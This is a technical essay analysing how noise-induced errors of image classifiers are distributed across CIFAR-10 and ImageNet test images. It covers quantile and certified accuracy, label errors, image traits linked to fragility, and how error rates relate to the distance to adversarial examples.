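Ford and colleagues estimated the noise error rate of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set for two networks, one trained and tested at a sigma of 0.1 and the other at 0.3. They call their plot of these rates a cumulative distribution function, but their example gives the share of images at or above a rate, as a cumulative error curve does. At a sigma of 0.1, about 40% of the images had a noise error rate of at least 0.1%.

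This is the leftmost point of the curve, which starts at 0.1%. That suggests about 1,000 draws per image, the number Ford and colleagues used in a related experiment. If so, the 40% are the images with at least one observed error, and some images fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. An image with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of showing no errors in 1,000 draws, and one with a true rate of 0.03% has a 26% chance of showing at least one.

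Ford and colleagues concluded that there are "many errors around most images in the test set". Their figure shows that about 60% of the images have an error rate below 0.1% at a sigma of 0.1, so it does not support "most" at that threshold. The statement could still be true at a much lower threshold, since an image with one error in a million draws also has errors around it. A thousand draws per image are too few to test this.

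The statement is more plausible for the network at a sigma of 0.3. Ford and colleagues also report average accuracy for networks trained and tested at six other noise strengths. The average noise error rate rises from 4.0% at a sigma of 0.00625 to 9.6% at 0.075, 22.5% at 0.15 and 37.8% at 0.25, so it is above 37.8% at 0.3 if the trend continues. If no more than half of the images had a rate of 0.1% or higher, the rates of those images would have to average at least 75%. At a sigma of 0.1, the overall average is probably about 14%, so the 40% of images at or above the threshold average only about 35%. It therefore seems likely that most images have a rate of 0.1% or higher at a sigma of 0.3.

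About 4,000 of the 10,000 test images (40%) fail at least once in a thousand draws, so the errors do not come from only a few images. The remaining 6,000 each fail less than 0.1% of the time, so together they add less than 0.06 percentage points to the average error rate. If that average is at least 9.6%, more than 99% of the errors come from the first 4,000.

How evenly the errors are spread within that 40% is still unknown. All 4,000 images might fail 35% of the time, in which case the worst 10% of the test set would cause 25% of the errors. Or 1,400 images might always fail while the other 2,600 fail 0.1% of the time, in which case the worst 10% would cause 71% of the errors. Both patterns average about 14% and have the same leftmost point.

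Some images have intermediate error rates. In another appendix, Ford and colleagues add noise with a sigma of 0.05 to a single CIFAR-10 photograph, and an ordinarily trained network mislabels about 1.7% of the noisy copies.

### Quantile accuracy in weak noise

Robey and colleagues report quantile accuracy, written ProbAcc(ρ), for ten CIFAR-10 networks. This is the share of test images whose noise error rate is at most a tolerance ρ. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of images with a rate above ρ, so their results for tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10% give three points on the curve for each network.

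The noise is uniform and shifts each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.018. The table converts the results for five of the networks, all ResNet-18s. The last network is trained with Robey and colleagues' own method, which draws 20 noisy copies of each training image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss.

| Training | Clean error | Average noise error rate | Images above 1% | Images above 5% | Images above 10% |
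|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.62% | 8.69% | 20.83% | 15.80% | 13.65% |
| Random noise | 5.79% | 8.85% | 20.81% | 15.85% | 13.65% |
| PGD | 15.62% | 15.85% | 17.68% | 17.10% | 16.82% |
| TRADES | 19.58% | 19.75% | 21.35% | 20.88% | 20.62% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 6.18% | 6.23% | 11.45% | 9.37% | 8.55% |

These figures are enough to calculate a minimum share of errors for the images above 10%. For the ordinary network, the calculation starts with the most that all the other images could contribute to the average:

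- 79.17% of the images have a rate of at most 1%, so they add at most 0.79 percentage points
- 5.03% have a rate between 1% and 5%, so they add at most 0.25 points
- 2.15% have a rate between 5% and 10%, so they add at most 0.22 points

Images with error rates of 10% or less contribute at most 1.26 of the 8.69 points, or 14.5%. The 13.65% of images with rates above 10% therefore cause at least 85% of all errors. For the PGD network, the same calculation gives at most 0.88 of the 15.85 points, so 16.82% of the images cause at least 94% of the errors.

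The two networks still have very different curves. Images above the 10% threshold fail between 54% and 64% of the time on average with the ordinary network, and between 89% and 94% with the PGD network. The PGD curve is nearly level, falling by less than one percentage point between thresholds of 1% and 10%. The PGD network's results therefore resemble the concentrated test set, with about 17% of the images nearly always failing and the rest almost never failing. The ordinary network's curve falls by about seven points over the same range, so many more of its images have intermediate error rates.

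The intraclass correlation shows the same contrast, at least 0.42 for the ordinary network and at least 0.81 for the PGD network. These minimums assume the most even distribution compatible with the table, and the true values are probably higher.

#### How many draws the table rests on

Robey and colleagues describe using 100 draws per image to measure average noise accuracy. For MNIST, however, their appendix lists 10 draws for the average and 100 for quantile accuracy. It gives no number for quantile accuracy on CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 also used 100, an image counts as above 1% when it has at least two errors. An image with a true error rate of 0.5% would be counted as above 1% in 9% of cases, and one with a true rate of 2% in only 60%, so the 1% column is approximate.

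The 10% column is more reliable. An image with a true error rate of 1% has almost no chance of failing more than 10 times in 100 draws, so sampling error barely affects the conclusion that the images in that column cause most of the errors.

The method works less well when the average error rate is low. For an ordinary network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the average is 5.72%, and the 7.84% of images with rates above 10% cause at least 81% of the errors. For an ordinary network on MNIST, with shifts of up to 0.3, the average is only 1.18%, and 2.04% of the images have rates above 10%. The published figures show only that these images cause at least 17% of the errors, because the 96.66% of images with rates of at most 1% could contribute up to 0.97 percentage points, which is most of the average. A tolerance of 0.1% would be more informative, but it would take thousands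 of draws per image.

### How many noise errors are clean errors

The PGD network's average noise error rate is 15.85%, only slightly higher than its clean error rate of 15.62%. If the images it mislabels without noise are always mislabeled with noise, they account for 98.5% of its noise errors. For the ordinary network, the images mislabeled without noise can account for at most 65% of noise errors.

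Both percentages are upper limits, because noise sometimes corrects a clean error. On SVHN, Robey and colleagues tested a network trained with FGSM, a fast form of adversarial training that finds each altered image in a single step. The network mislabels 19.31% of the images without noise, but its average noise error rate is 14.45%. On average, it must therefore label at least a quarter of the noisy copies of those mislabeled images correctly. For the PGD network, the nearly level curve makes it likely that the same images fail with and without noise, but similar averages alone do not prove it.

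The table also gives a minimum for the share of images that fail because of the noise. With the ordinary network, 13.65% of the images have noise error rates above 10%, but only 5.62% are clean errors, so at least 8.03% (803 images) are classified correctly without noise and misclassified more than 10% of the time with it. The minimum is 1.20% for the PGD network and 2.37% for Robey and colleagues' method.

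At the stricter threshold of 1%, the minimum for the PGD network is 2.06% of the test set, or 2.4% of the images that it labels correctly without noise. PRBench tested a different PGD network with almost the same noise and found a similar share of such images, 1.99%, above the threshold. Adversarial training left few images that noise could disrupt, but it nearly tripled the number of errors on images without noise.

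Surprisingly, training on random noise made almost no difference in Robey and colleagues' experiment. Their noise-trained network had an average error rate of 8.85%, while Ford and colleagues' network, trained and tested in slightly stronger noise (a sigma of 0.025), averaged 5.2%. The networks differ in design and many training details, so the two results do not show how much training on noise helps in general.

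### Certified accuracy as an error curve

Research on randomized smoothing provides data for stronger noise, because it estimates p_A, the probability of an image's most frequent label in noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that the smoothed label stays the same if the image moves by less than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The proof uses the classifier with this p_A whose smoothed label is easiest to change. That classifier has a flat boundary, and moving the image a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The smoothed label doesn't change as long as this probability is more than one half, which gives the formula.

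Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images with the correct smoothed label and a guaranteed radius of at least r. To have that radius, an image needs a p_A of at least Φ(r/σ). Since its most frequent label is correct, its noise error rate is 1 − p_A, which is at most Φ(−r/σ). Certified accuracy at r therefore equals quantile accuracy at a tolerance of Φ(−r/σ). A radius of 1σ corresponds to a tolerance of 15.9%, 2σ to 2.3% and 3σ to 0.135%.

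Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, describe this conversion and recommend publishing the distribution of p_A directly. They trained a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at a sigma of 0.5. Its certified accuracy, the share of images with the correct label and a high enough p_A, is 68.7% at a radius of 0 (p_A of at least 0.5), 45.7% at 0.5 (at least 0.841), 23.7% at 1.0 (at least 0.977) and 9.4% at 1.5 (at least 0.99865).

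Subtracting such figures from 100% gives the points on the cumulative error curve in the next table. In every row, the training and test noise have the same sigma. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Test set and sigma | Images above 50% | Images above 15.9% | Images above 2.3% | Images above 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 18.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 76.3% | 90.6% |
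| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.5% | 76.2% | 94.0% | not listed |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 33.3% | not listed | 50.6% | not listed |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 42.8% | 54.2% | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 56.4% | 67.4% | 80.6% | 87.8% |

These figures come from 100,000 draws per image, far more than Robey and colleagues describe. But certification uses a lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence, which shifts the thresholds slightly. An image counts as below 0.135% only if it has about 100 errors or fewer in 100,000 draws, so the last column is closer to the share of images above 0.1%.

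The shift is much larger with fewer draws. At a sigma of 1.0, an image needs a p_A of 0.69 to receive a radius of 0.5 if the tester knows p_A exactly. Sun and colleagues calculate that with 100 draws and 99% confidence, it needs a p_A of about 0.81. Converting a published curve therefore requires knowing how many draws were used to produce it.

The ImageNet rows are also less precise. They closely match the results in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images, so each ImageNet share has a standard error of about two percentage points.

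In the table, about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images fail more than roughly once in a thousand draws at a sigma of 0.25, and about nine in ten do at 0.5. "Most images" is therefore accurate for these networks at these noise levels, but not for Ford and colleagues' network at the lower sigma of 0.1.

Networks trained and tested at the same sigma can still have considerably different average noise error rates. At a sigma of 0.25, Sun and colleagues' curve implies a rate of at most 29%, while Ford and colleagues report 37.8% for a Wide-ResNet.

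#### Share of errors

Applying the calculation used for quantile accuracy with more thresholds shows that the average noise error rate on CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 0.5 is between 22% and 43%. The 31.3% of images that fail more than half the time cause between 57% and 83% of the errors. Under the much weaker noise that Robey and colleagues used, fewer than half as many images caused at least 85% of the ordinary network's errors.

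At the same sigma, ImageNet has more images than CIFAR-10 at both ends of the range of error rates. Only 29% of ImageNet images have error rates between 0.135% and 50%, compared with 59% on CIFAR-10. The average error rate on ImageNet is between 23% and 50%, and the 42.8% of images with error rates above 50% account for between 75% and 96% of the errors.

Errors on clean images probably explain much of the difference at the upper end. An ImageNet classifier chooses among many more labels, and Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks mislabel about a quarter of the photographs even without noise.

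At the lower end, image size is a likely reason. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* points out that the subject of a larger picture stays recognizable at a higher sigma because it covers more pixels. The paper illustrates this with the same photograph at two sizes, both with a sigma of 0.5. The same sigma is therefore milder for an ImageNet photograph than for a CIFAR-10 one.

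### How concentration changes with sigma

Certified accuracy curves are easier to compare if each image gets a score of −Φ⁻¹(p_i), where p_i is its error rate under noise. An image that fails 50% of the time scores 0, and one that fails 2.3% of the time scores 2. For a linear classifier with two classes, this score is the distance to the boundary divided by sigma. If the scores are normally distributed across the test set, their mean and standard deviation describe the whole curve.

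For the five rows of the previous table that have enough data, this model matches the published certified accuracy at every listed radius to within about 1.5 percentage points. It also estimates the average noise error rate and the intraclass correlation.

| Test set and sigma | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Estimated average noise error rate | Estimated intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
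| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.98 | 2.24 | 21% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 34% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 48% | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.06 | 44% | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | −0.41 | 2.89 | 55% | 0.70 |

On both test sets, errors become more common and less concentrated as sigma rises. Some of this follows from the definition of the score. Doubling sigma for a fixed linear classifier halves every score and moves the error rates closer together. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the scores falls by only about a quarter each time sigma doubles, probably because each network was trained at its own sigma and learned to keep its boundaries further from the images.

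The estimates are least certain for images that fail more than half the time. Certified accuracy measures how many of these images there are but not how often they fail, so the model extrapolates their failure rates.

One result from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* provides a partial check. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph at a sigma of 0.25, the smoothed classifier gave a wrong label to 23% of the photographs. Its rule for abstaining implies that the correct label appeared on at most 33 of the 100 copies of each of these photographs, an observed error rate of at least 67%. A normal curve through the two available points for this sigma predicts that about 30% of photographs have error rates that high. The two figures are compatible because the classifier abstained on another 12% of the photographs, some of which may also have had error rates of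 at least 67%.

The estimated averages are harder to check because the networks differ. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 networks averaged error rates of 34.8% at a sigma of 0.4 and 40.3% at 0.6, somewhat below the 44% estimated for ResNet-50 at 0.5. A correlation of 0.78 is therefore a rough figure, but the fall from weak to strong noise is consistent on both test sets.

Clean errors are another reason for this fall. In weak noise, most of the errors can come from images that the network mislabels even without noise, while strong noise adds many new errors. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet networks show how the limit changes. Each row is a different network, tested without noise and with noise at the sigma shown.

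| Sigma | Clean error | Average noise error rate | Largest possible share of noise errors from clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5% | 26.1% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 24.8% | 29.1% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 25.8% | 34.8% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 26.7% | 40.3% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 27.6% | 46.0% | 60% |

At a sigma of 0.8, at least 40% of the errors must come from photographs that the network labels correctly without noise, compared with at least 6% at a sigma of 0.1. A very concentrated curve in weak noise may therefore show little more than the mistakes the network makes without noise.

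### How training changes the curve at a fixed sigma

Even modest changes in training can shift the whole curve. The original CIFAR-10 network in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and Sun and colleagues' version were both trained with Gaussian noise at a sigma of 0.25, but the original has more errors at every threshold.

| Noise error rate | Original network, images above | Sun and colleagues' network, images above |
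|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 18.7% |
| 15.9% | 39% | 33.3% |
| 2.3% | 58% | 50.0% |
| 0.135% | 75% | 67.6% |

Sun and colleagues' network has fewer images above each of the four thresholds, so it is better at all four tolerances. The improvement may come from their use of four noise samples per image in training.

Other changes in training improve one part of the curve and worsen another. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, the network adversarially trained with PGD had fewer images with error rates above 1% than the ordinary network, but more above 10%. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in newer training methods for randomized smoothing. These methods lower the error rates of images that were already rarely misclassified, but leave more images misclassified over half the time than plain Gaussian training does.

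## Which images are fragile

When Robey and colleagues added weak uniform noise to test images, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 13.65% of the images more than 10% of the time. A tester who lists such images can look at them to find out why they fail. Some have a wrong label in the test set, and some are so ambiguous that people disagree about them. The network gets others wrong even without noise. It labels the rest correctly until noise pushes them across a nearby boundary between two classes.

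### Sorting the worst images

To sort the images above a chosen threshold, the tester:

1. asks several people to label each original picture, without showing them the test label or the classifier's answer
2. runs the classifier on the original picture
3. records which wrong labels the noisy copies receive, and how often

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| People agree on a label that differs from the test label | Wrong test label |
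| People disagree, or accept several labels | Ambiguous image |
| People accept the test label, but the classifier is wrong without noise | Clean error |
| People accept the test label, and the classifier is right without noise | Nearby boundary |

The human check comes first because an image with a wrong test label usually looks like a clean error. People can use the wrong labels from step 3 to see what to look for. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph labeled "Dalmatian" that also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks recognize the ball, which makes them less likely to give the expected answer.

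The last row can be the largest group. Without noise, Robey and colleagues' ordinary network correctly labels more than half of the images whose noise error rate is above the 10% threshold.

### Wrong labels set a floor

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph labeled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. If a classifier answers "suspension bridge" for every noisy copy, the image has a noise error rate of 100%, and no improvement in the classifier can lower it. Wrong labels therefore keep the right end of the cumulative error curve above zero.

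*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated how common label errors are. An algorithm flagged images whose label disagreed with a network's predictions, and five online workers checked each flagged image. A label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of them thought it applied to the image. This method misses any error that the algorithm does not flag, so other estimates tend to be higher.

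| Test set | Label errors, Northcutt and colleagues | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | 11.1% to 15.7% |

The other estimates come from *Hard or Mislabeled* (Guo, 2026), which compared the original labels with about 50 human votes per image for CIFAR-10 and with two complete relabelings for ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues, who produced one of the relabelings, put ImageNet's error rate at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C reuses ImageNet's photographs and labels, so it has the same errors.

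Many of these cases are ambiguous images with no obvious correct label. Of the 54 label errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed in CIFAR-10, the workers agreed on a different label for only 18 and reached no majority for 32.

A perfect classifier's curve on ImageNet's original labels would stay level at about 12% almost to the right-hand edge. The floor is lower for real networks because they reproduce some of the labeling mistakes. Guo found that a ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the ImageNet images and that 28% of these, or about 7% of the test set, have wrong labels. Another 4% of the test set also has wrong labels, but the network's answers match them.

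The ResNet-50 in the previous section misclassified 42.8% of ImageNet images more than half the time under noise with a sigma of 0.5. If wrong labels affect it similarly, they account for roughly 7 to 11 of those percentage points, or a sixth to a quarter of the group. On CIFAR-10 they contribute much less, at most 0.8 of the 13.65 points in Robey and colleagues' experiment. But a CIFAR-10 classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 100 errors on images without noise, and wrong labels could explain more than half of them.

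Label errors are most common among the images that classifiers most consistently get wrong. All 66 of the ImageNet classifiers in Guo's main group misclassified the same 1,892 images. Among those that relabeling clearly resolved, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. When Guo tested the classifiers on eight random crops of each of the 1,892 images, the classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. This suggests that the extreme right of an ImageNet curve mostly reflects problems with the labels, although the test used crops rather than pixel noise.

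### Color and contrast

Han and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by their estimated robustness to Gaussian noise and looked at the extremes in each class. The least robust images tended to have neutral colors and an object similar in color to its background, while the most robust tended to be bright, with an object that stood out clearly. This makes sense, since a small change can hide an object that barely differs from its surroundings.

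The observation comes from looking at example pictures without measuring their contrast. A tester could check it by correlating the noise error rate with the difference in average color between the object and the background. On ImageNet, the boxes that Volkov and colleagues drew around objects would help. Measuring the effect of clipping would also be important, because clipping weakens the noise in high-contrast images and could produce the same pattern by itself.

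Han and colleagues also tested whether a small network could learn to tell the two kinds of image apart. They took the 25 most robust and 25 least robust images from each CIFAR-10 class and trained the network on 90% of them. It classified about 92% of the remaining images correctly. They then repeated the experiment with images chosen by softmax confidence, the probability that the original classifier assigns to its own answer. The small network scored 58%, while guessing would give 50%.

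The 92% score shows that something visible separates the most robust images from the least robust. Recognizing robust classes could not have produced this score, because each class supplied equal numbers of both kinds. But only about 50 of the experiment's 500 images were used for testing, so the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from 81% to 98%. The interval for the 58% runs from 43% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A larger version of the experiment used CIFAR-100, a harder task, with about 500 test images. It gave 74% against 55%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

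Several things remain open:

- The CIFAR-10 experiment left out the 95% of test images between the extremes, which are probably harder to tell apart.
- The small network may have used contrast, color or some other feature. Training it on images with equalized contrast would be one way to find out.
- The robust group may include images that the classifier always gets wrong, since Han and colleagues do not use the true label.

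The 58% shows that the small network does not separate high-confidence images from low-confidence ones well. It doesn't measure whether confidence predicts noise errors. Han and colleagues tested that separately by correlating confidence with robustness, and found a weak correlation for an ordinary network and still only a mild one for networks trained to be more robust.

### Differences between classes

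Han and colleagues found that, for an ordinary ResNet18, CIFAR-10's frog images are much more robust than its airplane images. In FashionMNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, sandals are much more robust than pullovers. This may be because airplanes often appear gray against a pale sky and pullovers resemble the coats and shirts also in FashionMNIST, but the study did not test these explanations.

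Randomized smoothing can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and measured the smoothed classifier's accuracy on each class. A class's accuracy is roughly the share of its images with a noise error rate below 50%.

| Sigma | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class |
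|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The gap between the best and worst classes doubled from 26 percentage points at a sigma of 0.12 to 52 at 1.0. Cats did worst at both noise levels, while automobiles did best at the lower one and ships at the higher.

Mohapatra and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the region that each class occupies among all possible images. If other classes surround a region, most noisy copies of an image just inside its edge fall outside it. Smoothing then assigns that image to a neighboring class, so the region shrinks. A larger sigma shrinks the region further until it disappears. They prove that this shrinkage occurs for regions of certain shapes and show that training on noise does not necessarily prevent it.

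The imbalance is far more extreme for networks trained without noise. At a sigma of 0.5, accuracy was 0% for more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes, while the best class reached 98%. The network probably assigns almost every very noisy picture to that class.

### The image or the network

Han and colleagues describe robustness as depending on both the model and the image. The best evidence on how much each contributes comes from errors on clean images, without added noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training images. Of these networks, 36.2% labeled one test image correctly and 60.7% labeled another correctly. Whether a network got one of these images right had almost no bearing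 on whether it got the other right.

Jordan's figures also show how often two networks fail on the same images. Write ε_i for the share of training runs that mislabel image i without noise. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs is the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) divided by the number of images. Jordan reports that this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for 10,000 images, so the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) is 0.021. The average error rate is 5.58%, which gives:

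chance that a second run repeats an error = 1 − 0.021/0.0558 ≈ 62%

If errors fell on images at random, the chance would be only 5.6%. By the law of total variance, differences between images account for about 60% of the variance in clean errors, and the random seed accounts for the other 40%, so retraining a network replaces more than a third of its clean errors with new ones.

Networks with very different designs also tend to fail on the same images. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 11 such networks on ImageNet. They classed 46.0% of the images as "trivial", meaning that at least 10 networks labeled each one correctly, and 11.5% as "impossible", meaning that at most one did. When they removed both groups from a set of similar comparisons, agreement between many pairs of networks fell almost to chance.

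Wrong labels probably explain much more of the "impossible" group than Meding and colleagues thought. They concluded that label errors explain little of this pattern, but they relied on a list of errors covering only about 6% of ImageNet. In Guo's data, four models all failed on 10.8% of the images, a group of similar size, and 41.4% of those had wrong labels.

An image that is difficult for many models is not necessarily fragile in noise. A network may give the same answer to every noisy copy of a mislabeled photograph. A gray airplane against a gray sky may be easy for every network until noise hides it. Researchers also report different traits for difficult and fragile images. In Meding and colleagues' experiments, people correctly identified which of two images was easier for networks 81.4% of the time. The difficult images more often contained several kinds of object, lacked a clear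 main subject or showed something in an unusual way. For fragile images, Han and colleagues instead noticed color and contrast. The two groups asked different questions, so the difference in traits is only weak evidence that the two kinds of difficulty have different causes.

Training can change which images are difficult. Kaplun and colleagues tracked accuracy on individual images as networks improved and found similar patterns across network designs. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet behaved very differently on CIFAR-10 from those trained from scratch. The researchers also collected 1,000 images on which ordinary networks' accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points as their accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. The pretrained networks did not show this reversal, so the images were not inherently difficult.

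Noise error rates may depend more on the random seed than clean error rates do, although none of these experiments measured them. Jordan estimated that accuracy on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points between training runs, after removing the effect of the limited test set. On sketches of the same objects, it was 0.257 points. Noisy images, like sketches, are unfamiliar to a network trained without noise. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a much larger effect for certified robustness, which requires a proof that no small change to an image alters its label. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between the best and worst networks was 83%. Certification is a much stricter test than random noise, so noise error rates may vary far less.

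A direct test would be to train two networks with different seeds and estimate every image's noise error rate for both. A correlation near one between the two sets of rates would mean that fragility depends mainly on the image, at least for that training method. The noise draws for the two networks must be independent, and the tester has to correct the variance of each set of rates for sampling error before calculating the correlation.

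### The same images in different noise

No published study seems to have tested whether the same images fail under different types of noise. Han and colleagues' result for linear classifiers gives some reason to expect this for Gaussian and uniform noise of equal standard deviation. The ranking of images by error rate may differ for shot noise because it is stronger in bright areas.

A tester can use existing tools to measure how much the most fragile images overlap between noise types, for example by listing the 100 most fragile CIFAR-10 test images under Gaussian noise and the 100 most fragile under shot noise. If the two rankings were unrelated, the lists would share about one image. Images that are misclassified without noise or have wrong labels are likely to appear on both lists, so it is best to remove them first. The tester should also make two lists from separate sets of Gaussian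 draws. Their overlap shows how much of any disagreement between the noise types comes from sampling error.

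## What the distribution implies about the nearest error

Adversarial examples are errors very close to an image. In the talk *The Robustness Problem*, which draws on the 2019 study with Ford, Gilmer describes an adversarial example as "the nearest error". Any classifier that makes mistakes has a nearest error, so only its closeness to the original image needs explaining.

Ford and colleagues argue that the distance from an image to the nearest error is about what the error rate in noise predicts. Attacks succeed on most images, so this explanation works only if most images also have errors in noise. If a few images produced all the noise errors, the rest would still have adversarial examples nearby, and errors in noise could not explain them. The argument therefore depends on the distribution of error rates, because the average doesn't show whether the errors are spread across most images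 or concentrated in a few.

### From an error rate to a distance

If a linear classifier's boundary is at distance d from a correctly labelled image, the image's error rate in Gaussian noise follows from the same reasoning as the estimator of Han and colleagues:

p = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for d gives the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at a sigma of 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. In an image with only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

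The formula does not include the number of pixels. Extra pixels make the noise longer, but nearly all of that extra length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label, so the gap between random and adversarial perturbations widens with image size. In an example from Gilmer, a 1% error rate for random perturbations of length 79 implies an error at a distance of only 0.5.

The guaranteed radius in randomized smoothing has the same form, but it applies only to the smoothed classifier's label. The underlying network can still have an error much closer to the image.

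### Why the average gives the wrong distance

The formula applies to one image at a time. At a sigma of 0.1, it gives these distances:

| Noise error rate of the image | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a trillion | 0.70 |

If the average noise error rate is 1% and every image has that rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away from each image. If instead 1% of the images always fail and the others fail once in a trillion draws, the average is still 1%, but the nearest error is about 0.70 away for 99% of the images. For those images, putting the average into the formula gives a third of the correct distance. For the images that always fail, the correct distance is zero, because a linear classifier that has an error rate above 50% on an image already mislabels the original.

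The table also shows that the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing an image's error rate from 1% to one in a trillion, a factor of ten billion, only triples the distance. Even if errors are extremely concentrated in a few images, every image can therefore still have an adversarial example fairly close to it, as long as no image's error rate is exactly zero. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at a sigma of 0.6, the error rate must be below 10^−15 before the nearest error is more than 5 away.

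This weakens the link between the 2019 cumulative curve and the argument it supports. In the linear case, the 40% of images with rates of at least 0.1% each have an error within 0.31. The other 60% could have their nearest errors at 0.35 or at 3, and a thousand draws per image would not be enough to distinguish the two.

### Testing the formula on real networks

To avoid tiny error rates, the paper's main experiment looked for the sigma at which the network misclassifies 1% of a test image's noisy copies. If the linear formula holds, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times that sigma, so an image whose nearest error is 0.70 away should reach 1% at a sigma of about 0.30. Ford and colleagues then searched for each image's nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss.

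Three of the five networks tested were trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training, one on noise with a sigma of up to 0.4, and one with adversarial training. The other two were ImageNet networks, one with ordinary training and one trained on noise. Most of the plotted points were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the two plotted quantities, sigma and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on sigma and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

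This is good evidence that the formula gives the right scale. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because each point is the median of a group of 50. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, and it can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

The paper also gives distances for a few single images:

| Image | Sigma | Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Distance from the formula | Distance found by the attack |
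|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, errors labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, errors labelled as a poodle | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

(For the second image, the paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1% rather than 0.21%.)

The panda is a less clear-cut case than the table suggests. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary at that distance would make about 38% of the noisy copies errors. The paper does not report how many of them the network labelled "indri", so we can't tell whether the formula failed here.

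For the first photograph in the table, Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the mislabelled noisy copies. A typical noisy copy at this sigma is about 2.8 from the original, but the average of the mislabelled copies was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. A roughly flat boundary would produce this result, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise that run along the boundary and leaves the part that crosses it.

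An earlier paper, *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), did this calculation in reverse. It measured how far MNIST images had to move along the gradient before the label changed, then used those distances to estimate the error rate in Gaussian noise. The estimates fit the measured rates well.

### A bound that holds for every classifier

The distance formula assumes a flat boundary, but a related result needs no assumption about the classifier. It concerns the distance from a noisy copy of the image to the nearest error. Let p be the noise error rate of one image at a given sigma. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for any distance r:

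share of noisy copies within r of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

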